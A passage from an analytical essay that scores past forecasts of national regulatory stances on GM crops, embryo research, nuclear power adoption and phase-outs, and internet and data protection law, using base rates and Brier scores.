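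Even then, the European Commission could legally have approved crops on its own. It had done so in 1997 for a GM maize that most ministers had refused to support. The application for that maize had come through France, which in 1999 was among the countries that pledged to block new GM crops.

Part of the explanation is that Green politicians became environment ministers in Italy in 1996 and in France in 1997, while the "mad cow" crisis was damaging trust in food regulators. But Germany also had a Green environment minister by 1999 and did not join the five. A forecaster who knew about the elections would have considered a halt more likely, but not certain.

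The debate had also moved beyond the safety questions OTA had concentrated on. OTA had noticed a proposal for a "fourth hurdle", which would have required makers of veterinary products to show the products' social and economic effects as well as their safety, quality and efficacy. By November 2000, a Canadian advisory committee had commissioned a report on such matters, *International Approaches to Non-Science Issues in Regulating the Products of Biotechnology* (Silverman, 2000), with sections on the practice of ten jurisdictions.

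The EU resumed approvals in 2004, mostly for imported food and animal feed. Cultivation hardly recovered, and farmers in the EU still grow only one type of GM maize. A forecast in 1996 that the EU's stance would not change would have been wrong within about two years. The same forecast in 1999 would have been wrong about imports after five years but would still be right about cultivation.

The largest change since then concerns gene editing, which can alter a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GM rules covered gene-edited plants. On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a looser regime for many of them, Regulation 2026/1388, which Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, summarise. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, a reprint of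 the European Parliament's announcement, gives more detail on its two categories:

- **NGT-1** plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, the law treats them like ordinary plants.
- **NGT-2** plants have more extensive changes. They still need a risk assessment and an authorisation under the GM rules.

A plant that tolerates herbicides or makes its own insecticide can't be NGT-1, however small the genetic change. Most GM crops on the market have these traits. As Regnault-Roger and colleagues point out, the law also offers no route for edited farm animals or microorganisms. Its rules start to apply two years after it enters into force, so around mid-2028. A 2023 prediction that the EU would loosen its gene-editing rules by the end of 2026 would be correct if judged by when the law was enacted, but not by when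 its rules start to apply.

The new law also ends, for some plants, the difference that OTA described best. In 1991 OTA observed that European rules depended on how an organism was made, while American rules depended on the product's intended use. That difference lasted 36 years, far longer than OTA's division of countries into strict and relaxed. This supports Jasanoff's view that a nation's way of regulating changes less than the strictness of its rules.

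### Paarlberg's four countries

Paarlberg graded the 1999–2001 policies of Brazil, China, India and Kenya in five areas, including biosafety, patents, trade and public research. The possible grades were promotional, permissive, precautionary and preventive. The biosafety grade matters most here because farmers could not plant a crop without biosafety approval. Permissive countries screened each crop for risks that scientists could demonstrate, while precautionary countries also held crops back because of scientific uncertainty.

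The grades for a single country sometimes conflicted. Brazil and India were spending public money to develop GM crops while their biosafety systems kept farmers from planting any. A single national score for "openness to GM crops" would have hidden the part of the policy that soon became important.

| Country | Biosafety grade, about 2000 | Main turning points | Position after them |
|---|---|---|---|
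| Brazil | Precautionary | 2003: government allows sale of illegally grown GM soya; 2005: new biosafety law | Permissive; second-largest grower after the United States |
| China | Permissive | 2001–02: tighter rules; 2023: first licences to produce and sell GM maize and soya seed | Permissive again, after two decades of caution on staple foods |
| India | Precautionary | 2002: cotton approved; 2010: minister blocks GM aubergine; 2024: split Supreme Court ruling on mustard | Precautionary; cotton only |
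| Kenya | Precautionary | 2012: ban on GM food imports; 2019: cotton approved; 2022: cabinet lifts the ban; 2025: court suspends the change | Cotton allowed, food crops caught up in litigation |

The later grades come from applying Paarlberg's definitions to events he hadn't seen, and some are open to argument. By these grades, a forecast of no change in the four countries would have been less accurate for 2015 than for 2026. In 2015 only India clearly had its original grade. Brazil had loosened, Kenya had a ban, and China was withholding permission to plant GM rice and maize that its own regulators had certified as safe in 2009. China has since returned to about its original position.

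The four countries also give a rough hazard rate for changes of grade. Brazil kept its grade for about four years, Kenya for 11 and India for all 25. If China changed in 2002, after one year, there were three changes in 41 country-years, or about 7% a year. If China's caution doesn't count as a change, there were two changes in 65 country-years, or about 3% a year. With so few cases, the judgement about China alone more than doubles the rate.

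Paarlberg called his study a snapshot and did not forecast the grades, but he described weak points in each system that later mattered. He noted that Brazil's biosafety commission wanted to approve crops but lacked the legal authority to make its decisions stand up in court, and that farmers were smuggling in soya seed from Argentina. The government legalised the smuggled harvest in 2003, and the 2005 law strengthened the commission's authority. In India, he noted that a committee under the environment ministry made the final decision. The environment minister blocked GM aubergine in 2010 after that committee had cleared it.

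He also judged China well. He thought it might hold back from GM food crops if consumers elsewhere in Asia continued to avoid them, even though the government was already allowing GM cotton. China did hold back, for about twenty years. He gave no probability or date, but his forecast was better than assuming that a government enthusiastic about GM cotton would soon approve GM rice.

This case supports expert judgment more than most of the evidence on expert forecasting does. Paarlberg knew who could stop an approval in each country, and that was more informative than the grade. Still, the useful remarks in a book are easier to spot after the events, and he described other weaknesses, such as Kenya's dependence on foreign donors, that explain less of what followed.

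### Embryo research

National laws on embryos have lasted better than policies on crops. Since 1990, Britain has licensed embryo research and Germany has forbidden scientists to destroy embryos for it. Both countries have amended the details, but neither has reversed its position in a combined 72 country-years. Even if each country had a 4% chance of reversing each year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no reversals over that period.

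Political scientists have tried to explain why countries chose different rules. In *Why do some states regulate embryo research while others don’t?*, Fink (2004) considered political parties, institutions, economic interests and religion, and he later measured how strict the laws were in 21 countries. In *Regulating Biomedicine*, Varone, Engeli and Rothmayr Allison tried to explain the rules on assisted reproduction and stem cells in ten European and North American countries. Both studies began from existing laws in a small number of countries, so even a good fit would be weak evidence that they could predict new laws.

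Using a crude version of the religious explanation, a forecaster would expect a national ban on destroying embryos for research in those of the ten countries where most people were Catholic around 2000, namely Belgium, France, Italy and Spain. The countries with such a ban today are Germany and Italy.

| Rule for the ten countries | Right in 2005 | Right today |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-Catholic countries have a ban | 7 | 6 |
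| No country has a ban | 7 | 8 |

The 2005 figures count France as having a ban because its 2004 law forbade embryo research, with exceptions. France replaced the ban with a system of permits in 2013. The religious rule does no better than assuming that no country bans the research, and it has become less accurate over time. A more careful measure of religion, such as how well churches organise rather than how many members they have, might do better.

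Party politics explains some of the misses. Belgium passed its liberal embryo law in 2003, when the Christian Democrats were out of government for the first time in decades. In the United States, according to AICGS (2011), Catholic and most Evangelical leaders opposed federal funding for embryo research, while scientists, biotechnology companies and patient groups supported it. This divide grew out of the abortion politics of the 1980s and began to weaken in the early 2000s. In 2009 President Obama removed most of President Bush's limits on this funding, so one could have predicted both policies from the president's party. But party was of little use for prediction in Britain in 2008, when Parliament rewrote the country's embryo law without dividing along the usual party lines.

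Rules on assisted reproduction have been less stable where courts could review them. Italy's 2004 law, one of the strictest in Europe, banned embryo research and the use of donated eggs and sperm, and limited doctors to creating three embryos at a time. The Constitutional Court struck down the three-embryo limit in 2009 and the donor ban in 2014, but the ban on embryo research survived.

### Courts, parties or trade

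Courts caused many of the surprises, usually by stopping what regulators had approved. In 1998 a Brazilian judge blocked GM soya by requiring a full environmental assessment. Kenya's cabinet lifted its ban on GM food in October 2022, during a severe drought and a few weeks after William Ruto became president. Opponents sued, and in March 2025 the Court of Appeal suspended the cabinet's decision until it had ruled on their appeal. A forecast based only on what the cabinet wanted would have predicted the end of the ban but not the suspension.

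The Philippines has also gone back and forth. It approved a GM maize in 2002, before almost any other Asian country had approved a GM food crop. In December 2015 its Supreme Court stopped field trials of a GM aubergine and struck down the government's GM rules, then reversed itself seven months later. The government approved Golden Rice, which is modified to produce a source of vitamin A, in 2021 and the aubergine in 2022. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for both. Farmers continued to grow GM maize throughout this period, including when the courts blocked other GM crops.

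Elected governments made most of the lasting changes of direction. Brazil is the best example, and it shows that party labels can mislead. President Lula's Workers' Party had opposed GM crops before taking office in 2003, but his government legalised them because so many farmers in the south were already growing them. Kenya's 2012 ban was also a cabinet decision, made after a French study linked GM maize to tumours in rats. The journal retracted the study a year later.

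Trade seems to explain slow caution better than sudden reversals. Paarlberg thought that exporting countries held back because buyers in Europe and Japan disliked GM food. In *Reinvigorating Genetically Modified Crops*, a later article in Issues in Science and Technology, he pointed out that four countries had 99% of the world's GM food and feed crops, and blamed the spread of Europe's rules. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against regulation, makes a similar argument in *Rethinking the Regulation of Bioengineered Crops*, citing China's refusal to approve new GM food crops after the EU moratorium began. But Brazil, one of the four countries, legalised GM soya even though it sold a lot of soya to Europe. The EU had approved imports of that GM soya in 1996, so the trade risk was smaller than it looked.

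Trade law also had a limited effect. The United States complained to the World Trade Organization about the moratorium in 2003, and a panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. By then the EU had already resumed approving imports, and the ruling did not bring GM crops back to European fields.

The role of courts suggests a simple structural indicator, which is whether a campaign group can ask an independent court to stop a permit. Among Paarlberg's four countries and the Philippines, groups could do this everywhere except China, the only one where litigation did not hold up a GM crop. The indicator fits all five cases, but they were chosen with the outcomes known, so it needs testing elsewhere. It also doesn't predict when a court will act. The Philippine Supreme Court first ruled against a GM crop thirteen years after the country's maize permit was issued.

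## Nuclear power: were the adopters and the phase-outs foreseen?

Farmers can plant a GM crop within a season of its approval, but a nuclear power station costs billions of dollars and usually takes more than a decade to plan and build. A reactor that supplies the grid is good evidence of a permissive stance, since a regulator must have licensed it, but a country without reactors may welcome them and lack the money to finish one. Forecasts of which countries would start using nuclear power are therefore partly forecasts of finance and construction. Phase-outs are a closer test of whether regulation can be predicted, because governments usually end nuclear power by passing a law.

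### How many countries would start

In 2010 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power, published a rare numerical projection. *Rising Expectations for New Nuclear Power Programmes* reported that some 60 countries were interested in nuclear power and projected that about 10 to 25 would commission their first plants by 2030. It added that "Agency projections are not predictions" and gave no probability for the range, but most readers would have taken the lower figure as the cautious one.

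Four countries have connected a first plant since then: Iran in 2011, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Belarus in 2020, and Bangladesh on 17 November 2026, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 supplies country's first nuclear energy* (2026). Turkey should be next, probably in 2027. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, hoped to start loading fuel there in December, according to World Nuclear News' *Akkuyu 1 fuel loading 'could start next month'* (2026), and Bangladesh took about six months to go from a loaded reactor to its first electricity. Egypt is building a plant and aims to start it in 2028, and Uzbekistan hopes to start a small reactor around 2029. That makes six or seven countries by 2030 if nothing goes wrong, well short of ten.

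The IAEA's own paper had the data for a better estimate. It counted 32 countries that had ever used nuclear power, only three of which (China, Mexico and Romania) had connected their first plant after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The other 29 had started over about 32 years, or 0.9 a year, and at that rate about 18 more would start from 2010 to 2030. At the rate after Chernobyl, three countries in 24 years, only two or three would. The agency's range therefore implied something like a return to the earlier pace. Six new countries would fall between the two estimates, closer to the one based on the post-Chernobyl rate.

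### Which countries, and when

The IAEA also sorted the interested countries by how far they had got. Its categories add up to 65 countries.

| Stage in 2010 | Countries | Connected by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Building a plant | 1 | Iran |
| Had ordered a plant | 2 | UAE |
| Had decided to build and was preparing | 10 | Belarus, Bangladesh |
| Actively preparing, no decision | 7 | None |
| Considering it, with a strong sign of going ahead | 14 | None |
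| Interested in the issues only | 31 | None |

The IAEA named only Iran and Lithuania, so the placement of the other three countries is inferred. The UAE had signed a contract with a South Korean group in December 2009, while Belarus and Bangladesh had decided to build but had not yet ordered reactors.

These stages were far more useful than the headline range. Of the 13 countries that had at least decided to build, four now have a plant, compared with none of the 52 others. The upper figure of 25 was implausible from the start because only 20 countries had begun active preparation. The agency also wrote that planning a first programme usually takes 10 to 20 years. Even the lower figure required ten of the 13 to finish. Lithuania dropped out after its voters rejected a new plant in a 2012 referendum.

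Converting the projection into probabilities makes it possible to calculate a rough Brier score, where lower is better. The right-hand column assumes that Turkey and Egypt were among the 13 and connect on time, and that no other country does.

| Forecast for the 65 countries | Score so far | Score if six connect by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| No country will connect | 0.062 | 0.092 |
| Ten will connect: 15% each | 0.066 | 0.088 |
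| Twenty-five will connect: 38% each | 0.162 | 0.169 |
| 50% for the 13 that had decided, 0 for the rest | 0.050 | 0.050 |

A forecast that expects ten newcomers and gives every country on the list the same chance does about as well as one that predicts none. Giving each country that had decided a 50% chance does better than either, and requires only the agency's table.

Governments' own target dates identified the serious candidates well but were very poor predictors of timing. Earth Track's *States with an Interest in Nuclear Power as of 2009* (2016) lists eleven countries that meant to have a plant by 2020, including all four that have since connected one, as well as Turkey and Egypt. Only Iran beat its date. The UAE was three years late, Belarus four and Bangladesh eleven. Turkey, which has yet to connect a plant, had aimed for 2014. The other five (Indonesia, Jordan, Morocco, Thailand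 and Vietnam) have not begun building. Vietnam cancelled its plans in 2016 and revived them in 2024. Jordan's problem was partly that conventional reactors were a poor fit for its small electricity system (The Loop, *Nuclear legitimacy is back, but geopolitical fragmentation limits deployment*).

Diplomats did no better on timing. Around 2008, the US State Department thought a dozen countries were seriously considering nuclear power within ten years. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Nuclear power how much more* names seven of them that had no reactors at the time: Azerbaijan, Belarus, Egypt, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Turkey and Vietnam. None had a reactor running ten years later, and only Belarus has one now. The IAEA considered Turkey the furthest along, but *Introducing nuclear power in Turkey* (Jewell and Ates, 2015) counts the current project as the country's sixth attempt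 in 60 years.

Sceptics had some success predicting what individual countries would do. Before the end of 2009, WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign network, doubted that the Baltic states and Poland used enough electricity to justify the plant Lithuania wanted them to share, and thought financing would be a major obstacle. The plant was never built, although Lithuania's referendum had at least as much to do with that as demand or financing.

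The IAEA became more cautious too. By September 2012 it expected only seven newcomers in the near term, according to InDepthNews' *Nuclear energy far from extinct*. That is close to the six or seven now likely by 2030. The agency did not name the seven, and the article's guess at them was wrong on several countries, since it included Lithuania, Poland and Vietnam but left out Egypt.

### Capacity and motive

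Jessica Jewell, an energy researcher, tried to predict which countries would succeed from their characteristics. Jewell (2011), in *Ready for nuclear energy?*, began with the countries that already had nuclear power and measured what they had in common. They were mostly large, wealthy and politically stable, with effective governments, and they had launched their programmes while electricity use was growing fast. Jewell then compared the 52 countries that the IAEA had listed as interested in July 2009 with these benchmarks, and sorted them into four groups:

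- 10 most closely resembled the established nuclear countries and were the most likely to build;
- 10 were uncertain because of political instability;
- 14 had less capacity and might need especially strong foreign help;
- 18 were less likely to build because both their capacity and their motivation were much lower.

This forecast was made in advance, though without probabilities or a deadline. Central European University, where Jewell did the research for a master's thesis, summarized it as showing that most of the countries waiting to start nuclear power programs lacked the capacity to do so. That conclusion has held up well, and it was a better guide than the IAEA's range.

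The ranking of individual countries looks less accurate. Only four countries have connected a first plant in the fifteen years since, so at least six of the ten that Jewell ranked likeliest to do so have not. Political instability was a sensible warning sign, but Turkey is about to finish a plant even though instability caused several earlier attempts there to fail.

The benchmarks also came from a period when most countries paid for their own reactors. In Bangladesh, Belarus, Egypt and Turkey, Russia has supplied the technology and much of the money. Bangladesh, among the poorest countries on the IAEA's list, signed an agreement with Rosatom in February 2011. Jewell had allowed for outside help, and the companion study, *A nuclear-powered North Africa*, concluded that countries in that region would most likely need it, as Egypt did. But a forecaster using the four groups would also have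 needed to guess which countries Russia would choose to help, and the countries' own features aren't enough to predict that.

### A model of 79 countries

Ten years later, in *Failing the formative phase*, Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021) fitted a statistical model to data from 79 countries between 1950 and 2018, 34 of which had adopted nuclear power. For each country and year, the model estimates the probability that the country connects its first sizeable commercial reactor to the grid. They excluded small early reactors that did not lead to larger programmes, so Pakistan counts as starting in 2000 rather than 1972.

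Their main results are odds ratios, which show how many times larger the odds become when a feature is present:

- Strong growth in electricity demand over the preceding years raised the odds more than tenfold.
- Importing over a quarter of the fuel used for electricity raised them threefold.
- A much larger economy (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale) doubled them.
- Voting like the United States at the UN raised them by perhaps half.
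- Opening the electricity market to competition halved them.

A tenfold rise in odds is slightly less than a tenfold rise in probability, and its effect depends on the country's starting probability. Suppose a country without strong demand growth has a 0.5% chance of connecting its first reactor in a given year. Strong growth would raise this to about 4.8%. Over twenty years, the chance would be about 10% without strong growth and about 62% with it. The 0.5% is invented, but the example shows why demand growth is worth tracking.

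In the model, the long pause after the 1980s happened because few countries were left that were both keen and able to adopt nuclear power. By then nearly every rich Western or Soviet-allied country with fast-growing demand already had it, except for fuel exporters such as Australia and Norway, and unstable Turkey. Accidents made little difference in the model, although two earlier studies that Brutschin and colleagues cite found that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl reduced construction. Events since the 2011 Fukushima accident support the 2021 study, at least for newcomers. The UAE, Bangladesh, Turkey and Egypt all began building reactors after the accident, as did Belarus, the country that Chernobyl had harmed most.

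The model explains the past, but it is not a tested forecasting tool, because Brutschin and colleagues report no test on cases they had left out. They also chose the 79 countries partly by the size of their grids in 2017, which nobody could have known in 1970. Someone using the model to look twenty years ahead would first have to forecast electricity demand, which is itself difficult.

Belarus, the UAE and Bangladesh provide a small informal test, because they adopted nuclear power after the data on grid connections ended. Bangladesh fits well, with fast-growing demand and gas reserves that the IAEA's 2010 paper expected to run out within about ten years. Belarus also fits, because it imported nearly all its fuel. The UAE does not, because it is a major fuel exporter, and the study found that such countries were unlikely to adopt nuclear power. It had money, a small population and a willing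 South Korean supplier, and it finished four large reactors.

A newer study of readiness will allow a fairer test of the approach. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How many countries are ready for nuclear-powered electricity?* names Malaysia, Vietnam, Brunei, Oman and Qatar as leading candidates because of their economies and institutions. The 2021 model would rate Brunei, Oman and Qatar poorly because they are major fuel exporters. If one of those three has a reactor by 2045, that will be some evidence that institutions and money predict adoption better than the need for energy does.

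### Open and closed states

Political scientists have done most of the work on predicting which countries would stop. In the 1970s, movements with very similar aims opposed nuclear power across the rich democracies, with very different results. *The nuclear power controversy in Western Europe*, an article in Resources magazine, noted that countries short of energy tended to defend their nuclear programmes, but that this didn't explain the difference between the two largest cases. West Germany imported 58% of its energy and France 75%, yet their debates went in very different directions.

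*Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt 1986) proposes that the structure of the state shaped both how anti-nuclear movements protested and how governments responded. A state is open if outsiders can easily get their demands heard by parties, parliament and officials, and closed if they can't. It is strong if the government can carry out what it decides, and weak if courts, regions or private companies can hold it up. Movements in open states work through official channels, while those in closed states confront the government. Strong states can either change course or ignore the protest, while weak ones end up in a stalemate.

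Kitschelt was explaining events up to the mid-1980s, but he defined structures as features whose changes are too slow to matter over the period studied. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether his four categories would have predicted later events.

| Country | Kitschelt's type | What it implies | Policy since 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Closed, strong | Protest changes little | Reactors still supply about two-thirds of its electricity |
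| Sweden | Open, strong | Government takes up the protesters' demands | Dropped its plan to close every reactor by 2010; still runs six |
| United States | Open, weak | Delay and stalemate | Few new reactors and no national ban |
| West Germany | Closed, weak | Confrontation and stalemate | Closed its last reactor in 2023 |

The theory is right about France and the United States, but its predictions for Sweden and Germany are wrong, or at best hold for only the first decade or so. However, a forecaster in 1986 who assumed that each country would keep its existing policy would have had the same results. At the time, Sweden's policy was to leave nuclear power by 2010, and Germany's was to keep it.

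The categories are also open to dispute. Kriesi, in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, kept the distinction between open and closed states but thought that Kitschelt had confused formal institutions with whoever happened to hold power. Kitschelt had called Germany closed, but Kriesi, judging by institutions alone, classed it as fairly open because its regions and courts give protesters several ways in. The same theory would therefore lead to different forecasts for Germany depending on which classification was used.

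Kriesi's version fits later events rather better. Kriesi expects challengers to be able to block policies in weak states, and classes Germany and Switzerland as weak and France and the Netherlands as strong. Germany has since closed its reactors and Switzerland has banned new ones, while France and the Netherlands still use nuclear power and want more of it. All four cases fit, although Kriesi was writing about protest movements in general and not forecasting nuclear policy.

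Court rulings show how these details change. Kitschelt pointed out in 1986 that no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had ever permanently revoked a nuclear licence. Two years later, Germany's Federal Administrative Court annulled a permit for the Mülheim-Kärlich plant, and the reactor, which had run for about a year, never operated again.

The sociologist James Jasper disagreed with the emphasis on structure. In *Nuclear Politics* (1990), he compared France, Sweden and the United States and found that their policies were still quite similar in 1973, although their institutions were already very different. Their policies diverged in the few years after the oil crisis, depending on who won the arguments inside each government. In France, engineers who believed in the technology were in charge and committed the country to it before much public debate. In the United States, people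 who compared costs and benefits had more influence, and the costs were rising. In Sweden, the parties competed over the issue, and an opponent of nuclear power became prime minister in 1976.

Jasper's account fits later German policy better. In 2000 a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed to phase out nuclear power, and it made the phase-out law in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010 and reversed that decision in 2011. The constitution, the courts and the federal system were the same throughout, so they can't explain three changes of direction in about a decade. But forecasting with Jasper's theory requires knowing who will be in office and what they will come to believe. Jasper didn't dismiss structure altogether, and Brutschin and colleagues cite him for the view that centralised governments such as France's can build reactors against their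 citizens' wishes.

Three or four countries are too few to choose between these accounts. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* widens the comparison to 18 OECD countries but stops before Chernobyl, and so before most of the decisions that would test it.

### Fukushima and five European governments

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Later that year the IAEA cut its projections of world nuclear capacity in 2030 by 7–8%, to a range of 501–746 gigawatts. Capacity is still below 400 gigawatts, so even the low projection was much too high. Slow construction accounts for more of the error than closures.

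European governments reacted to the same accident in quite different ways. The table gives the rules in force at three dates.

| Country | End of 2010 | End of 2011 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Reactors could run until about 2036 | All had to close by 2022 | None running |
| Switzerland | New plants possible with a licence | Unchanged, but the government had announced that it would not replace old plants | New plants banned |
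| Italy | 2009 law opened the way for new plants | Voters had repealed it | No legal route to a new plant |
| Belgium | All reactors had to close by 2025 | Unchanged | Phase-out law repealed |
| Britain | New plants welcome | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Someone who predicted in December 2010 that all five stances would hold for fifteen years would have been right only about Britain, for a Brier score of 0.8. The same prediction a year later would have scored 0.4, or 0.2 if the forecaster had counted the Swiss announcement as a change already made, although the Swiss ban came into force only in 2018, after a referendum. A 50% forecast for each country would have scored 0.25. These five countries are well known because they changed their stances, so the scores are worse than a random sample would produce, but they show how much a persistence forecast can depend on when it is made.

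The Fukushima accident was unforeseeable, but national reactions to it were easier to predict. Germany and Belgium had already passed phase-out laws once, Italy had closed its reactors after a 1987 referendum, and Swiss voters had approved a ten-year halt to new plants in 1990. Britain had made no such decision. A forecaster in the week after the accident could have guessed that countries that had turned against nuclear power before would do so again, because the parties, the voters and sometimes the draft laws already existed. This rule works for these five countries. It fails for Sweden, where voters had backed an eventual phase-out in 1980 but parliament had allowed replacement reactors in 2010, and the newer policy stayed in place after the accident. The rule is also stated here in hindsight, so its fit may overstate how predictable the reactions were.

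Domestic politics added to the pressure for a phase-out in Germany. Merkel suspended the reactor life extension three days after the tsunami, with an election in Baden-Württemberg less than two weeks away. Her party lost there anyway, and a Green became the state's premier. Parliament passed the phase-out that summer by a huge majority.

To explain the contrast with Britain, Brutschin and colleagues mention Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone's argument that the two countries differ in the "quality of democracy". This is hard to use for prediction, because Britain's democracy changed little between 2003, when the government had no plans for new reactors, and 2008, when it invited companies to build them. British policy has also been much steadier than construction. In 2011 ministers hoped the first new plant would open around 2018, but none is running yet.

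### Phase-out dates and how many governments kept them

Actual exits from nuclear power are rare. In the 25 years to mid-2024, only Germany and Lithuania stopped generating nuclear electricity, according to a chapter on newcomers published by BMK, Austria's climate ministry. About 31 countries had reactors at the start of that period, so there were two exits in roughly 775 country-years, or 0.26% a year. At that rate, a country with reactors has about a 5% chance of giving them up within twenty years. This is probably the best starting estimate for a country whose government has never promised to leave.

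Governments that have promised to leave belong in a different reference class. A closing date in law is a forecast by the people with the most power to make it come true, and it is much easier to score than a theory. Leaving out Lithuania, which closed its reactors as a condition of joining the EU, four governments set a date for a complete exit that has now passed:

- **Sweden** aimed for 2010 and abandoned the date in 1997.
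- **Germany** aimed for the end of 2022 and finished on 15 April 2023.
- **Belgium** aimed for 2025. It had closed five of its seven reactors by then, but kept the other two until 2035 and repealed the law.
- **Taiwan** aimed for 2025 and closed its last reactor that May.

Two of the four countries with phase-out laws gave up nuclear power, Germany three and a half months late. The laws were therefore no better than chance at predicting whether a country would leave, although a forecast of how many reactors Belgium would close based on its law would have been mostly right.

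Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put pressure on the nuclear phase-outs in Germany and Belgium, because both countries depended on gas for electricity and its price soared. Belgium agreed the following month to keep its two newest reactors open. Germany had closed three of its last six at the end of 2021 and extended the remaining three only briefly. The Greens were in government in both countries, so party doesn't explain the difference. A possible explanation is that Belgium had already postponed closures in 2013 and 2015, while the German operators had spent a decade preparing to stop.

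Elsewhere, the reversals mostly followed elections. In 2012 Japan's government proposed to end nuclear power by the 2030s and lost office three months later. Its successor began restarting reactors in 2015, and in January 2026 the operator of the Fukushima plant restarted one at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. South Korea adopted a gradual phase-out under one president in 2017 and dropped it under the next in 2022.

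Other governments are partway through changing their policies. In August 2025 the Swiss government asked parliament to lift the ban on new plants, and in October Italy's cabinet approved a bill to create a legal route for them. Both proposals need parliamentary approval, and opponents in either country can try to force a referendum, which is how both countries got their current policies. A forecast based on what ministers want would therefore overestimate the chance of change. In the United States, where the stance never formally changed, World Nuclear News reported in November 2026 that the regulator had issued a construction permit for a small modular reactor plant in Texas.

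Germany is the phase-out country least likely to return to nuclear power, even though Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called the exit a mistake. The operators are dismantling the reactors, so a new law would not be enough to bring them back. Belgium was able to reverse its policy with a single vote in 2025 because two of its reactors were still running. Whether the plants still exist is easy to check, and it may be the most useful structural indicator for forecasters in this subject.

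Spain will be a fifth case. Its government and utilities agreed in 2019 to close the country's seven reactors between 2027 and 2035, but in 2025 the owners of Almaraz, the first plant due to close, asked to keep it open until 2030. Based on the four earlier promises, Spain has about an even chance of completing its phase-out by the end of 2035. The owners' request and Belgium's reversals suggest the chance is lower.

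## Internet and data protection law: how many countries, which ones and when

Countries still regulate the internet differently, so there are national stances to forecast. These differences would have faded if governments had been unable to control the internet. Many people in the 1990s expected this because the internet, unlike a reactor, had no location to which a government could send inspectors.

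### The forecast that governments would lose control

John Perry Barlow, who had co-founded a civil liberties group for internet users, put this view most boldly in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* in February 1996. He told governments that they had no moral right to rule online and no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". He acknowledged that China, Germany, the United States and others were trying to restrict the internet, but expected their controls to work only "for a small time".

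David Johnson and David Post, two American lawyers, set out a legal argument for a similar conclusion that year in *Law and Borders*:

1. Law depends on geography. A state has power over the people inside its borders, who feel most of the effects of what happens there and have a say in the rules. The border also warns travellers that the rules are about to change.
2. A web page is available everywhere at once, so none of this applies to it.
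3. No state therefore has a better claim than any other to regulate the page, and a state that tries will either fail or impose its law on everyone else.
4. The sensible solution is to treat cyberspace as a separate place, where users and system operators make the rules.

The online service CompuServe cut off access to some discussion groups after German prosecutors objected to them, but Germans with another internet connection could still read them.

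In March 2000 President Clinton told an audience in Washington that China was trying to crack down on the internet, wished it good luck, and compared the attempt to nailing Jell-O to the wall.

None of these forecasts included a probability, and only Clinton's could be tested by whether a named country, China, managed to control the internet. His forecast was wrong: China has since blocked Google, Facebook and Wikipedia, and its own companies remove what the government forbids. A persistence forecast would have done better, because China was already restricting the internet in 2000.

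Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu explained the mistake in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006). Their main example is a French case against Yahoo, whose American auction site offered Nazi memorabilia that was illegal to display for sale in France. Yahoo said it could not tell which visitors were French. In 2000 an expert panel told the court that Yahoo could identify about 70% of them from their internet addresses, and perhaps 90% if it also asked visitors where they were. Yahoo was already showing French visitors advertisements in French. In January 2001 it removed the Nazi items from its auctions altogether.

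Goldsmith and Wu argue that a government can enforce its internet laws without catching every user, by pressuring the companies that users depend on, such as internet providers, search engines and banks. This works as long as the companies have staff or money within the government's reach. Some people will get around such controls, but the controls only have to make forbidden material hard enough to find that most people give up. The CompuServe case therefore proved less than it seemed to, since a ban that determined people can evade may still work on everyone else.

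Only the claim about enforcement failed. Johnson and Post were right that one country's rules would spill over into others, as they did when Yahoo dropped the items for everyone. Barlow's claim about moral right was not a forecast, so it can't be scored. Goldsmith and Wu also expected the internet to split between competing American, European and Chinese visions, seventeen years before Bradford described three models of the digital economy.

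### Counting countries

Data protection law, which limits what organisations may do with information about people, has a much better record of forecasts. Sweden passed the first national law in 1973. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor, has published a count of the countries with such laws about every two years since 2011, and has often forecast future counts.

The earliest of these forecasts is in Greenleaf (2013), *Sheherezade and the 101 Data Privacy Laws*. He counted 99 countries with data privacy laws in mid-2013 and thought the laws would probably be "ubiquitous" within a decade, meaning almost all the economically significant countries and most others would have one. By March 2023 his count was 162, and he concluded that the laws had become ubiquitous, as reported in Swift (2023), *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows*.

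The forecast was right, but Greenleaf's definition made it easier to get right. To count, a law must contain a basic set of principles drawn from early international agreements, but it need not cover both government bodies and companies. The United States counts because its Privacy Act of 1974 covers federal agencies, although Congress has never passed a general law on what companies do with personal data. The count would have misled an American company that used it to predict its own obligations.

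In his 2019 survey in Privacy Laws & Business, Greenleaf projected that at least 137 countries would have data protection laws by 2020, because countries had been adopting them at about 5.5 a year. The count reached 142, partly because he found older laws he had missed.

*2020 Ends a Decade of 62 New Data Privacy Laws* (Greenleaf and Cottier, 2020) projects that more than 200 countries and self-governing territories will have data privacy laws by the end of the 2020s if the trajectory continues. The Privacy Laws & Business publication of the same title gives the underlying figures. Ten new countries adopted such laws in the 1970s, 10 in the 1980s, 20 in the 1990s, 40 in the 2000s and 62 in the 2010s. Another 62 would bring the total to 204.

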